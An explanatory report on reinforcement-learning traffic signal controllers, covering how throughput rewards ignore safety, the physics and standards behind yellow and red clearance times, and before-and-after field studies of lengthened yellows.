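# Safety constraints and throughput rewards in reinforcement learning for traffic signals

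## How traffic signals work and what a learning controller decides

Traffic signal control divides green time at an intersection among streams of traffic that cannot all cross at once. Most cities have used timing plans that engineers work out in advance from traffic counts, or simple rules that hold a green while detectors register cars. Since the mid-1990s, researchers have also tried reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical score called the reward.

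Most of this work rewards the program for improving traffic flow, through shorter queues, less waiting or more vehicles served. Such a throughput reward is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that the program optimises in place of what people want from a signal. People also want to cross safely, which a count of queued cars doesn't measure. In *The Real Deal*, a review of the obstacles to using learned controllers on real streets, Chen, Fang and Sadeh (2022) call the domain high-stakes because mistakes may kill people. The harm a throughput reward can do depends on which decisions engineers give the program and on what the rest of the signal equipment does regardless of it.

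### One cycle at a four-way intersection

Engineers group compatible traffic movements into phases, and all the movements in a phase have green at the same time. (American controllers number each movement separately, and their manuals call each one a phase, so a green for two opposing left turns counts as two phases.) Where an east–west main street crosses a north–south side street, and each has its own left-turn lanes, a simple cycle repeats four phases in order: main-street left turns, main-street through traffic, side-street left turns, and side-street through traffic.

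Once a phase turns green, it must stay green for at least a set time, called the minimum green. The first edition of the *Traffic Signal Timing Manual* from the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), since replaced by a second, gives typical values of 7 to 15 seconds for through traffic on a major street with a speed limit of 40 mph or less, and 2 to 5 seconds for a left turn. These values are based on what drivers expect. If the light turns yellow just as they begin to move, it surprises them, and FHWA warns that too low a minimum may lead to more rear-end crashes.

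Pedestrians crossing alongside that traffic need longer. They get a walk signal, typically for seven seconds, to step off the kerb, and then a flashing "don't walk" signal that should last until they reach the other side. Engineers calculate the length of the flashing signal by dividing the crossing distance by a walking speed. At 3.5 feet per second, a 60-foot street takes 17 seconds to cross. Where pedestrians are likely but have no push button, the minimum green has to cover both signals, which take 24 seconds in this example.

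Minimizing delay, by contrast, favors shorter minimum greens. FHWA cites simulations by Lin in which delay was lowest with minimum greens under four seconds and rose slightly as the minimum increased from four to eight seconds. Even so, a program that set the minimum green by delay alone would tend towards a value below the usual range for a major street and far below what pedestrians need.

How the green ends depends on the type of signal. Under pre-timed control, it ends after a fixed time. Under actuated control, where detectors register vehicles, it ends when a long enough gap opens in the traffic, or when a maximum green runs out while somebody is waiting on another phase. A yellow light then warns drivers that their permission to proceed is ending. Wisconsin DOT's *Highway Traffic Signals*, that state's version of the national Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices, recommends a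 yellow time of 3 to 6 seconds, with longer values for faster roads. Engineers calculate it from reaction time, speed and braking. A red clearance time may follow, when all conflicting movements have red so that vehicles still inside the intersection can leave. Practitioners who use a standard value choose 0.5 to 2 seconds, according to a survey that FHWA cites. The side street gets its green after the yellow and red clearance times, which together are called the clearance intervals.

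Left turns need a separate decision because they cross the path of oncoming cars. In a protected left turn, the driver has a green arrow and oncoming traffic has red. In a permitted left turn, the driver has an ordinary green or a flashing yellow arrow, and must wait for a gap in oncoming traffic and yield to pedestrians. A signal may use both in one cycle, or switch between them by time of day. Permitted turns save time because drivers turn during a green that is already running, but drivers must judge the gap themselves. *SafeLight* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2023), which builds left-turn rules into a learned controller, cites many studies in which permitted turns reduced delay but worsened safety. One guideline it adopts treats permitted turns as unsafe where the 85th-percentile speed of oncoming traffic (the speed that 85 per cent of drivers do not exceed) is above 45 mph.

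### Between the software and the lamps

A roadside cabinet holds the equipment that runs the signals. Its central part is the controller unit, which "selects and times signal displays" (*Traffic Control Systems Handbook*). Montgomery County's *Specifications for NEMA TS2-1992 Actuated Controller Assemblies* (1998), for example, also list flashers, detectors, a power supply, a malfunction management unit, and load switches, which turn the lamps on and off at the controller's command.

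A conflict monitor is the oldest kind of safety override covered in this report. It is separate hardware that guards against the controller giving conflicting movements the right of way together. MARC's *OGL traffic signal basics* (2023) explains that in the Kansas City region, the monitor overrides the controller and sets every signal head to flashing when it detects an unsafe condition. Wisconsin DOT requires an independent flasher that keeps working even if somebody removes the controller, the monitor or both. For malfunctions, TxDOT's *Flashing Operation* calls for flashing red on all approaches. Drivers must treat a flashing red as a stop sign, so the intersection becomes an all-way stop, which is slow but familiar to drivers.

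A learning program placed upstream of this equipment, however badly trained, should therefore not be able to give two crossing streams a green light at the same time. But the monitor is designed only to catch faults, so it will not prevent a lawful sequence of greens that makes drivers brake hard or keeps pedestrians at the kerb for three minutes.

### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning replaces the fixed rules for choosing greens with a rule that a program learns by trial and error. At each step, the program receives a state, which is a numerical description of the intersection, and selects an action, such as which phase to show next. Traffic moves, and the program receives a new state and a reward that scores the outcome. The rule that links states to actions is called the policy. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over time.

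Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, simulate a four-way intersection with the full set of phases that American field controllers use. The program's only input, called its state, is eighteen numbers: the number of vehicles in each of ten approach lanes and how long each of eight numbered movements has had green. The state doesn't include vehicles' speeds or distances from the stop line, so the program cannot tell whether a car can stop comfortably. Leaving out speeds and positions is common. In an earlier survey that Chen and colleagues draw on, queue lengths account for 38 per cent of state designs, and vehicle positions and speeds for 6 per cent each.

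The best action now may be a bad one a minute later, when the cars it released have jammed the next street. Many algorithms handle this by estimating a value for each action a in each state s:

Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the reward for the current step, s′ is the state that follows, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in that state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards. With γ at 0.99, the value Kwesiga and colleagues use, a reward a hundred decisions ahead carries about 37 per cent of the weight of an immediate one. Once the estimates are good, the policy is to take the action with the highest Q. Other algorithms, including the one Kwesiga and colleagues use, train one neural network to output the policy directly and a second to estimate how well that policy performs.

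An untrained policy acts more or less at random, so it is trained in a simulator. The most popular one in this field is SUMO, an open-source program that moves each vehicle individually and lets outside software change the lights. Kwesiga and colleagues trained for 5,000 episodes of one simulated hour each, or about 208 days of traffic at a single intersection. The policy also learns whatever the simulator gets wrong about drivers.

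### Actions and rewards

Designs differ in what they let the program choose. In the most limited kind, the program decides every few seconds whether to hold the current phase or move to the next. A freer design lets it pick any phase at any decision point, so it can skip a phase or return to one out of turn. Kwesiga and colleagues do this with eight permitted combinations of movements. A third design keeps the order of phases fixed and lets the program adjust only the length of each green from one cycle to the next, which changes the least for drivers. Chen and colleagues report that 62 per cent of published designs have the program choose the next phase and its duration, and 32 per cent work on whole cycles.

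Most of the common throughput rewards are the negative of a sum, so the program gets a higher reward by keeping that sum small.

| Reward | Usual form | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Queue length | r = −Σ qᵢ | q: vehicles queueing in lane i |
| Waiting time | r = −Σ wᵥ | w: seconds that vehicle v has waited |
| Delay | r = −Σ dᵥ / D | d: time vehicle v has lost against free flow; D: a fixed maximum, for scaling |
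| Vehicles served | r = N | N: vehicles that crossed since the last decision |
| Pressure | r = −Σ (inᵢ − outᵢ) | in, out: vehicles on the way in and on the way out, for approach i |

Queue length is the most common measure, used in 30 per cent of the surveyed papers, followed by delay at 13 per cent and waiting time at 9 per cent. Another measure, pressure, is high when vehicles pile up before the intersection while the road beyond it is empty, so a program that minimises pressure sends traffic where there is room for it.

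No formula in the table has a term for danger. For example, a controller might end a green at either of two moments, each of which leaves ten cars queued and so earns a queue reward of −10. At one, the road upstream is empty. At the other, a group of fast cars is just short of the stop line, and the lead driver may brake while the one behind accelerates. The rewards are equal, so they don't teach the controller to prefer the empty road. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *C2T* that pressure and related rewards favour aggressive clearing of queues and carry little information about safety or comfort.

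Under a throughput reward, clearance intervals are almost entirely lost time. If each phase change takes five seconds of yellow and red, and a 90-second cycle has four changes, clearance takes up 20 seconds of the cycle, though the time lost is somewhat less because drivers keep entering during part of the yellow. A program that could shorten those intervals would increase throughput without losing any reward, at least until a simulated crash blocked the road.

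### What the program can change, and what it cannot

So it matters a great deal whether the program can change the clearance intervals. In many designs, the program chooses only which phase is green and for how long, and fixed logic inserts the yellow and red clearance times that engineers have set. In the controller of Kwesiga and colleagues, for example, each phase runs through its minimum green and clearance intervals regardless of the policy's output, and the program decides again only when a change is feasible.

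The review by Chen, Fang and Sadeh mentions a study in which the program could also set yellow intervals and was penalized for emergency braking. An American city could not let such a program adjust yellow from one cycle to the next. Wisconsin DOT, in line with the national manual, prohibits such changes within a timing plan. It also prohibits shortening the red clearance time from cycle to cycle, with a narrow exception for some left-turn sequences, but the controller may extend it when a detector predicts that a vehicle is about to run the red. The controller may shorten the walk signal for an approaching fire engine, but not the yellow.

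The program cannot change the clearance intervals, but it still affects an intersection's safety in several ways, including how often it switches the signal. Through traffic on each approach faces 40 yellows an hour with a 90-second cycle and 60 with a 60-second cycle, and at each yellow, any driver near the intersection must quickly decide whether to stop. If the yellow is too short for a driver's speed, that driver may be in the dilemma zone, the stretch of road from which a driver can neither stop comfortably nor enter the intersection before red.

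The order of phases also matters. Suppose a controller ends the eastbound green but lets westbound traffic continue and adds the westbound left turn. An eastbound driver waiting to make a permitted left turn sees yellow, assumes oncoming drivers see it too, and turns in front of them. Wisconsin DOT prohibits this sequence unless special conditions hold and a sign warns drivers that oncoming traffic has extended green. A program that picks phases freely could choose this sequence whenever the queues favoured it. Kwesiga and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing only protected left turns at their test intersection, which adds some delay. If a program can choose the left-turn treatment itself, a throughput reward will tend to favour permitted turns because they save time.

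When Kwesiga and colleagues tested their controller on a traffic pattern absent from its training, most of the busier movements did better than under conventional actuated control, but two side-street left turns with 60 vehicles an hour each did slightly worse. They attribute this to a reward that adds up delay over the whole intersection, so that movements with few vehicles may get less priority. Because that reward counts only vehicles, it leaves out pedestrians entirely, including those who give up waiting and cross against the signal. Chen, Fang and Sadeh cite a survey in which only one of 160 papers accounted for pedestrians.

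Designers can build safety into such a controller in four ways, which differ considerably in what they can guarantee. They can subtract a penalty from the reward when something unsafe happens. They can set a constraint, which makes the problem a constrained Markov decision process, where the program maximises expected reward while keeping the expected value of a risk measure, such as the number of near misses, below a limit. They can use an action mask, a rule that removes forbidden actions before the program chooses. Or they can add a shield, a separate override that checks each chosen action against a safety rule and replaces the action if it breaks the rule. A conflict monitor would instead shut down normal operation altogether.

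## How engineers calculate yellow and red clearance times

Engineers set the clearance intervals, which most learned controllers leave unchanged, with a short calculation about a single car. Three General Motors researchers, Gazis, Herman and Maradudin (1960), described the dilemma zone that a badly timed yellow creates in *The Problem of the Amber Signal Light in Traffic Flow*, and their equation gives the shortest yellow that removes it. The Institute of Transportation Engineers (ITE), a professional association, put the equation into its handbook in 1965. Most American agencies still use some version of it or rely on engineering judgement, according to *Traffic Signal Change and Clearance Interval Pooled Fund Study* (Cesme, Stevanovic and colleagues, 2023), a research review that FHWA commissioned in coordination with state and local agencies.

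### The kinematic equation

| Symbol | Meaning | Usual value |
|---|---|---|
| Y | yellow time | |
| R | red clearance time | |
| v | speed of the approaching car | 1 mph is 1.47 ft/s |
| t | time the driver takes to react | 1 s |
| a | comfortable braking rate | 10 ft/s² |
| g | slope of the road as a fraction, negative downhill | 0 on level road |
| W | distance from the stop line to the far side of the conflict area | |
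| L | length of the car | 20 ft |

Suppose the light turns yellow as a car approaches on a level road. The driver travels a distance vt before touching the brake. Braking at a steady rate a takes another v²/(2a). So the driver can stop comfortably from any distance of at least

vt + v²/(2a)

A driver who carries on at the same speed covers vY while the light is yellow, and so can enter before red from any distance up to vY. If vY is shorter than the stopping distance, drivers between the two distances can do neither. The gap closes when vY equals the stopping distance, and dividing both by v gives the kinematic equation:

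Y = t + v/(2a)

With at least this much yellow, anyone too close to stop has time to enter.

The yellow time Y has to last only as long as a driver needs to cover the stopping distance without slowing down. People often confuse it with the time a driver needs to stop, which is much longer. From 45 mph, a driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 10 ft/s² takes 7.6 seconds to stop, while a driver who continues at 45 mph covers the same distance in 4.3 seconds.

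On a slope, gravity helps or hinders the brakes, and the equation becomes

Y = t + v/(2a + 64.4g)

where 64.4 is twice the acceleration of gravity in ft/s². A downhill grade of 5 per cent raises the yellow at 45 mph from 4.3 to 4.9 seconds.

The red clearance time covers a car that enters at the last instant of yellow. It has to travel the width of the intersection plus its own length before its rear bumper is out of the way:

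R = (W + L)/v

If W is 80 feet and the car is 20 feet long, R at 45 mph is 1.5 seconds. A faster car needs a longer yellow but a shorter red clearance.

### Three seconds of yellow at 45 mph

At 45 mph, a car travels 66 feet per second, so the equation gives a yellow time of Y = 1 + 66/20 = 4.3 seconds. A 3.0-second yellow would be 1.3 seconds shorter than that.

The driver still needs 66 + 66²/20 = 284 feet to stop, but covers only 3.0 × 66 = 198 feet before the light turns red. The dilemma zone is the 86 feet between those two distances. A driver 240 feet from the stop line when the yellow appears can either brake at 12.5 ft/s², a quarter harder than the comfortable rate, or enter 0.6 seconds after the light turns red. Just beyond 198 feet, stopping requires braking at 16.5 ft/s², about half the acceleration of gravity. Drivers near the far edge of the zone can stop at the comfortable rate,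 but if they keep going, they enter 1.3 seconds late.

A car that enters that late has little of the red clearance time left to cross. In the 80-foot intersection above, the cross street gets its green 1.5 seconds after the red begins. A car that enters 1.3 seconds into the red needs 1.5 seconds to clear the intersection, so it is still inside for the first 1.3 seconds of the cross street's green.

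The number of drivers caught in the zone depends on the traffic. A car crosses the zone in 1.3 seconds, so in a lane with a steady flow of 600 cars an hour, roughly one yellow in five begins with a car in the zone. At 40 yellows an hour, that is about nine drivers an hour in that lane. Most of them will brake hard or get through without harm, which is part of why a short yellow can go unnoticed.

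### What a shorter yellow gains

Cutting those 1.3 seconds from each of four phases frees 5.2 seconds in a 90-second cycle, or about 6 per cent. Over an hour, a program could turn nearly three and a half minutes into green time.

Traffic would not gain all of the 1.3 seconds removed from each phase, because drivers already use part of the yellow. In an Arizona study by Wortman and Fox that Cesme and colleagues review, about 95 per cent of the last cars to go through were four seconds or less from the intersection when the yellow began. Some of them will have entered in the fourth second of yellow, which a three-second yellow would remove. If traffic used half a second of the removed time on average, the net gain would be 0.8 seconds per phase, or 3.2 seconds per cycle, which is under 4 per cent.

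The figure of 5.2 seconds also holds only if all four phases serve traffic at 45 mph. A side street at 30 mph needs 3.2 seconds of yellow, so cutting the yellow to 3.0 seconds would free just 0.2 seconds.

A throughput reward would also credit the controller for red-light running. Drivers who used to enter in the fourth second either stop and wait, which lowers throughput, or run the red light. If they run it, they still count as vehicles served, and nearly all of the 5.2 seconds then appears as a gain in the controller's score because more people are running the red light.

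The kinematic equation for yellow time does not include the number of vehicles, so it gives the same yellow at 3 a.m. as at rush hour. A long queue on the side street does not justify shortening it. In reinforcement learning terms, the equation acts as a constraint that engineers set before any optimisation begins.

### What the American manual requires

The legal requirements for yellow and red clearance times are less strict than the physics. FHWA's *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices for Streets and Highways* (MUTCD) is the national standard for signs and signals. FHWA issued the 11th edition in December 2023, and states had two years from January 2024 to adopt it. The latest version, Revision 1, took effect on 5 March 2026. FHWA (2026) describes its changes as technical corrections with "no substantive impact" in *National Standards for Traffic Control Devices*, the rule that introduced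 the revision.

The manual's text, as adopted by Wisconsin DOT, requires agencies to determine the yellow and any red clearance time "using engineering practices", but the manual contains no equation. The signal must then show the durations the agency determined. In provisions labeled guidance, which are not binding, the manual recommends a yellow time of 3 to 6 seconds. It also recommends a red clearance time where engineering practice calls for one, with a limit of 6 seconds except at very wide intersections and on one-lane, two-way roads.

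A three-second yellow on a 45 mph road therefore falls within the recommended range, even though it leaves a dilemma zone of 86 feet. The obstacles to using it are the duty to use engineering practices and the advice to keep longer yellows for faster roads. Some states have gone further. Washington State Legislature's *Traffic control signals* (2012) makes the manual's minimum law, so no yellow in the state may be shorter. On a plain reading, that minimum is three seconds, so the statute rules out a 2.5-second yellow but does not affect the three-second yellow in this example.

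The manual bans varying the yellow time from cycle to cycle within a timing plan, but it lets the same controller use different yellow times in different plans. An agency could lawfully use one yellow time in its morning plan and another in its night plan if engineering practice supports both. A program that chooses between such plans would also indirectly choose the yellow time.

Agencies may not warn drivers of an upcoming yellow with a flashing green or a vehicle countdown, because research has found that such displays increase crashes. They may, however, use warning beacons on signs ahead of the intersection.

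State law also determines what the yellow must allow time for. In 39 states, by Cesme and colleagues' count, a driver may enter at any time during the yellow and may still be in the intersection when the light turns red. Ten others allow entry on yellow only if the driver cannot stop safely. West Virginia also requires the driver to leave the intersection before the light turns red. Under that rule, the yellow must include the crossing time, which raises it from 4.3 to 5.8 seconds in the example.

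### Two guidelines and the speed to use

The "engineering practices" come mostly from two documents. The first is *Guidelines for timing yellow and all-red intervals at signalized intersections*, which the National Cooperative Highway Research Program published in 2012 as NCHRP Report 731. In it, McGee, Moriarty and colleagues kept the kinematic equation and checked its constants against drivers' behaviour. Drivers took an average of 1.0 second to start braking and slowed at an average of 10.08 ft/s², which supported the traditional values.

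Engineers prefer to use the 85th-percentile speed for v, so that the yellow suits nearly all drivers, but many agencies lack the staff to measure it. The posted speed limit is less accurate, but McGee and colleagues found that adding 7 mph to it gives a close estimate for through traffic. On a 45 mph road, the equation should then use 52 mph, which gives a yellow of 4.8 seconds.

With a yellow of 4.3 seconds, a driver going 52 mph faces a dilemma zone of about 40 feet. Liu, Herman and Gazis (1996), two of whom wrote the original paper, nevertheless defended basing the yellow on the speed limit. They showed that a yellow calculated for the limit with their formula can remove the dilemma for drivers at or below that speed. But the measurements behind NCHRP Report 731 suggest that many drivers exceed the limit, and this yellow doesn't protect them.

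Rounding also changes the yellow time. In a table in the Baltimore Metropolitan Council's *Yellow Change Interval for Through Movement*, the ITE method adds 7 mph to the speed limit and rounds the result up to the next multiple of five. The 45 mph road then gets a yellow for 55 mph, which is 5.1 seconds. The state highway administration's method adds 5 mph and gives 5.0 seconds. The same equation can therefore give the same level road a yellow anywhere from 4.3 to 5.1 seconds long.

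Assuming a high speed when calculating red clearance is risky because it shortens the estimated time a vehicle needs to cross the intersection. Arizona DOT's *Traffic Engineering Guidelines and Processes* (2018) uses the posted speed, which gives a longer red clearance than the 85th-percentile speed would but adds delay. Later research for Arizona DOT found that the department's method produced lengthy red clearance times at interchanges with large conflict areas, and that its yellow times might not meet the needs of the state's drivers.

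McGee and colleagues instead subtracted one second from R, reasoning that drivers facing a new green take time to get moving. That is true of drivers waiting at the line, but Cesme and colleagues report that the same research found no start-up delay for cars that roll up to the intersection just as their light turns green. In the 80-foot example, with v at 52 mph, the subtraction cuts the red clearance from 1.3 seconds to 0.3. North Carolina shortens long red clearances by leaving out the length of the car and, when the result exceeds 3 seconds, averaging it with 3, so that 5 seconds becomes 4.

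### Turning vehicles and Järlström's objection

The second document is ITE's *Guidelines for Determining Traffic Signal Change and Clearance Intervals*, released in February 2020. It departs from the traditional equation in response to an objection from Mats Järlström, of Beaverton, Oregon. The derivation above assumes that a driver who doesn't stop continues at full speed. But a driver turning left must slow down before the turn and so takes longer to cover the same distance. A yellow calculated for through traffic may end before the driver has covered it.

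His extended equation lets the driver brake to a turning speed and then hold it. Write u for the speed at which the car enters the intersection. Reacting takes t. Braking from v to u takes (v − u)/a and uses up part of the stopping distance. What is left is u²/(2a), and at speed u the driver covers it in u/(2a). The sum is

Y = t + (v − u)/a + u/(2a)

For through traffic, u equals v, so the middle term is zero and the equation reduces to the old one. ITE also uses u instead of v to calculate the red clearance for turning cars, and it subtracts a start-up delay for the next stream of traffic. Where engineers have not measured speeds, ITE suggests 20 mph for u on left turns.

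The difference is large on fast roads. ITE's *An Update on Traffic Signal Change and Clearance Intervals* (2023) compares the two equations for left turns. The yellow rises from 3.2 to 3.9 seconds at 30 mph, and from 4.7 to 6.9 seconds at 50 mph. At 6.9 seconds, it exceeds the national manual's maximum of 6 but stays within ITE's cap of 7.

NCHRP Report 731 handles turning drivers quite differently. It assumes that they approach at 5 mph below the limit and then applies the traditional equation. The two guidelines agree on through traffic and disagree sharply on turns, as a level road with a 45 mph limit illustrates:

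| Method | Yellow for through traffic | Yellow for protected left turns |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional equation at the speed limit | 4.3 s | 4.3 s |
| McGee and colleagues (NCHRP Report 731) | 4.8 s | 3.9 s |
| ITE's 2020 guideline | 4.8 s | 6.1 s |

Järlström's logic is hard to fault if turning drivers hold their full approach speed until the yellow appears and then brake at 10 ft/s², as the equation describes. Many engineers doubt that they do, and believe that turning drivers begin to slow gently well before they could know the light will change. Jerome, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Determining Yellow Change and Clearance Intervals for Left-Turning Phases*, using the recorded paths of connected vehicles in Ann Arbor. Left-turning drivers in free-flowing traffic did slow down, as Järlström held, but they usually started before the critical distance and at a moderate rate.

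That early braking changes the calculated yellow time considerably. If a driver was doing 50 mph but has already slowed to 35 when the yellow appears, the extended equation gives 4.7 seconds, the same as the traditional equation gives for a driver still doing 50. The traditional equation is right in this case only because two errors cancel, and it would give too short a yellow for a driver who slows later or less. The dispute is therefore about where drivers begin to brake, which researchers can measure.

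The guideline's standing is also disputed. At the ITE webinar where the comparison appeared, Alan Davis, Georgia's state traffic engineer, said that the new element had not gone through a ballot or peer review. The traffic engineering committee of the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials had asked ITE to rescind the guideline and was advising states not to adopt it until more research was done. ITE says that it released drafts for comment in 2015, 2018 and 2019 and held an appeals meeting before its board approved the text. It calls the guideline voluntary and plans to start work on an update when FHWA's research nears completion. Colorado DOT's *Guidelines for Traffic Signal Vehicle Change and Clearance Intervals* (2024) draw on NCHRP Report 731 and ITE's 2015 draft instead of the final guideline.

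### Which drivers the constants fit

Everybody in these disputes accepts a reaction time of t = 1 s and a deceleration of a = 10 ft/s², but both values depend on which drivers engineers choose to accommodate. McGee and colleagues found an average reaction time of 1.0 second, but 15 per cent of drivers took more than 1.33 seconds. A 2007 study by Gates and colleagues, summarised by Cesme and colleagues, found that 15 per cent of stopping drivers braked at 7.2 ft/s² or less. Using 7.2 ft/s² would lengthen the yellow at 45 mph from 4.3 to 5.6 seconds. These drivers probably need less time than that, because some brake gently only when they have room to.

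The kinematic equation fits drivers' behaviour worst on slow roads. In the same study, 74 per cent of drivers braked more gently than 10 ft/s² below 40 mph, compared with 31 per cent above it. Studies of drivers who carried on also found a poor fit at low speeds. Chang, Messer and Santiago observed seven intersections in Virginia and Texas in the 1980s and found that 95 per cent of those who carried on reached the stop line in less than about 4.5 seconds, whatever their speed. At 30 mph, the equation allows 3.2 seconds. Some researchers have concluded that a single yellow time of 4 to 5 seconds would work everywhere, though the best value varied from site to site.

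Drivers can also respond differently to a correctly timed yellow. At a Florida intersection with a 45 mph limit, Elmitiny and colleagues found that drivers about four seconds from the stop line were roughly as likely to stop as to go. With a 4.3-second yellow, these drivers can still enter before red, so none of them is in a dilemma zone as the equation defines it. But one driver may stop while the one behind goes, and no choice of Y removes that risk. Learned controllers do choose when to end the green, and that choice can reduce the risk.

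### Clearance times for each pair of movements

German practice starts from a different quantity. The guideline for signals there, RiLSA (short for *Richtlinien für Lichtsignalanlagen*), sets an intergreen time, which runs from the end of one green to the start of the next conflicting green and so contains the yellow. Engineers calculate it for each pair of conflicting streams:

intergreen time = crossing time + clearing time − entering time

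The crossing time is how long drivers may keep passing the stop line after green ends. The clearing time is how long the last of them takes to leave the shared area, and the entering time is how long the first driver of the next stream takes to reach it. The intergreen can be short if the paths cross close to where the departing car came in and far from where the new one starts.

In 2004, Muller, Dijker and Furth proposed a similar calculation for the red clearance time, called the conflict zone method. It subtracts the arriving driver's entrance time from the departing driver's exit time, and it allows for arriving cars that are already rolling. In their comparison, ITE's equation gave about 2 seconds, while the new method gave about 1 second before some phases and almost none before others. Unlike a cut in the yellow, this reduction removes time in which no two cars could have collided.

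American controllers can't easily use a separate clearance time for each pair of phases. As Cesme and colleagues explain, they set the clearance time by the phase that is ending, whatever comes next, so engineers have to allow for the following phase that needs the longest clearance. The difference between the two methods is larger when a program can pick phases in any order, like the one Kwesiga and colleagues trained. If such a program had a value for every pair, it could favour sequences that need little clearance. A throughput reward would encourage this, which would be harmless provided that the values are correct.

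### Whether a long yellow invites abuse

The usual argument against making every yellow long is that drivers would learn to expect it. FHWA's *Yellow Change Intervals*, a fact sheet for road agencies, warns that too short a yellow makes drivers run the red unintentionally, while too long a yellow leads them to treat it as more green and invites intentional red-light running. Because of this second risk, older guides often suggested a maximum of five seconds.

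Cesme and colleagues found only anecdotal evidence that long yellows or long red clearances make drivers respect the signal less, and the question remains open. Longer yellows are associated with fewer red-light violations. Their effect on crashes is less clear because studies report different results for which types of crash are affected and by how much.

After some 70 years of research, engineers have no agreed method for calculating the intervals, and Cesme and colleagues set out eight further studies to fill the gaps. For anyone who wants to optimise signal timing, the largest gap is the safety effect of shortening the yellow, which a throughput reward favours. Researchers have tended to examine the effects of lengthening it, and Cesme and colleagues found no study of how shortening it affects safety.

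## Before-and-after studies of changed yellow and red clearance times

Researchers measure the effect of longer yellow and red clearance times by counting violations or crashes at the same intersections before and after the change. In the better studies, they also count them at unchanged comparison sites. In its fact sheet on yellow times, FHWA summarizes this work as showing that well-timed yellows cut red-light running by 36 to 50 per cent, all crashes by 8 to 14 per cent and injury crashes by 12 per cent.

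The same figures appeared in FHWA's previous edition of the sheet and come from a 2011 report. Several studies support the figure for red-light running. The crash figures depend mostly on one study of 40 retimed intersections, and other results are mixed.

### Red-light running

FHWA's source is NCHRP Report 731. The draft of that report, *Guidelines for Timing Yellow and Red Intervals at Signalized Intersections* (McGee, Moriarty and colleagues, 2011), lists six studies in which engineers added about a second to yellow times that were too short. Red-light running fell by 36 to 90 per cent. Some of the studies were weakly designed, so McGee and colleagues settled on the range from the better ones, 36 to 50 per cent.

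Both ends of that range match results in the literature review of *Before and After Analysis of Changes to Yellow Time* (2018), a report by CUUATS, the transportation planning body for Champaign-Urbana, Illinois. Violations fell by 36 per cent in Philadelphia after the city changed its yellow times. They fell by half in the northern Netherlands, where van der Horst studied drivers for a year before and a year after yellow times were lengthened from 3 to 4 seconds. In a 2004 paper on urban intersections, Bonneson and Zimmerman also found a 50 per cent drop.

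In *Influence of traffic signal timing on red-light running and potential vehicle conflicts*, an earlier American experiment, Retting and Greene (1997) changed the timing at about ten urban intersections to bring yellow and red clearance times closer to values that ITE had proposed. They counted the signal cycles in which somebody entered on red and, as a more direct measure of danger, the vehicles still inside the intersection when the cross street got its green. Both counts fell and stayed lower.

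The second measure is useful because violations can fall after the yellow is lengthened even if nobody drives differently. A driver who enters half a second into the red would be entering legally if the yellow were a second longer. *Engineering Countermeasures to Reduce Red-Light-Running* (Bonneson, Zimmerman and Brewer, 2002) cites an estimate that about 85 per cent of red-light runners enter within the first 1.5 seconds of red. If those entries were spread evenly over the 1.5 seconds, an extra second of yellow would make 57 per cent of all violations legal with no change in driving. That is more than the 36 to 50 per cent reduction that McGee and colleagues accept, so some drivers probably respond to the longer yellow by entering later.

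A driver who now enters on yellow instead of red may still be safer. If the cross street's green also starts a second later, that driver has an extra second to clear the intersection. But if the agency shortens the red clearance time by a second, the cross street gets its green at the same time as before. Recorded violations would fall just as much, but drivers would have no extra time to clear the intersection. A violation count is therefore also a proxy, and an agency could improve it without preventing any crashes.

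### Whether drivers adapt

The benefit of a longer yellow could fade if drivers adapt, meaning they come to expect the extra time and go through later. The two reports that summarise Bonneson and Zimmerman's 2004 paper disagree about what it found. CUUATS cites it as finding that violations stay down for six months to a year, after which drivers adapt and continue running the red. Guerin's *Yellow Light Timing Change and All-Red Clearance Interval Timing Change Effectiveness Study* (2012) reports that drivers adjusted to the longer yellow, but not enough to undo the benefit.

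Guerin's version fits the field results better. Retting and Greene found a lasting improvement, and a more recent experiment in Phoenix, Arizona, was designed partly to answer this question. Wu, Karimpour and Jalali Khalilabadi (2023), in *Investigating Road Users' Compliance with Yellow and Clearance Time Intervals*, installed sensors at 12 intersections and counted violations per 1,000 vehicles per day. Some intersections kept their old yellow times as controls. At others, the city raised the yellow to the value in ITE's 2020 guideline and left it there, raised it in steps, or alternated between the old and new values every two weeks.

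Violations fell where the city left the longer yellow in place and stayed down for the rest of the study, while the control sites saw no significant drop. At the sites with gradual increases, the first 0.1 to 0.2 seconds made no clear difference for through traffic, but later increases did. Because violations had dropped before the yellow reached its full new length, Wu and colleagues concluded that the city might not need to adopt the 2020 values in full. For left turns, they recommended using the approach speed from NCHRP Report 731, which gives shorter yellows.

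*Understanding Drivers' Compliance Behavior* (Jalali Khalilabadi, Karimpour and colleagues, 2025) reports that violations fell by 83 per cent for through traffic and 72 per cent for left turns. These reductions are far larger than FHWA's and are the most recent of the field results. Like the team's 2023 report, the paper covers violations rather than crashes. Twelve intersections observed in two-week periods would have produced too few crashes to compare.

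Violations also fell at a single intersection in Denton, Texas, after the city lengthened its yellow from 3.5 to 4.5 seconds in April 2018. *Texas Town Finds Longer Yellow Lights Drastically Reduce Traffic Violations* (Gilboy, 2019) reports 19 violations in May 2018, down from 40 a year earlier, and 25 in September, down from 59. Every month for the rest of 2018 had fewer than 28 violations, the lowest monthly total of 2017.

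### From violations to crashes

Bonneson, Zimmerman and Brewer tested several countermeasures, including longer yellows, at ten intersections in five Texas cities. They also compared how often drivers ran the red at each intersection with its crash record over three years. Right-angle crashes, in which a car hits another crossing its path, rose exponentially with the frequency of red-light running. An extra violation a day would therefore add more crashes at an intersection where drivers already run the red often than at one where they rarely do.

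This comparison is between ten intersections, though, and doesn't track crashes at one intersection before and after its violations fell. Busy or badly laid-out intersections could have more violations and more crashes for other reasons. A longer yellow also mainly removes violations in the first second or so of red, but Bonneson and colleagues expect the worst crash risk to come from drivers who enter several seconds late. Many of those drivers are inattentive or indifferent to the signal, so an extra second of yellow won't stop them.

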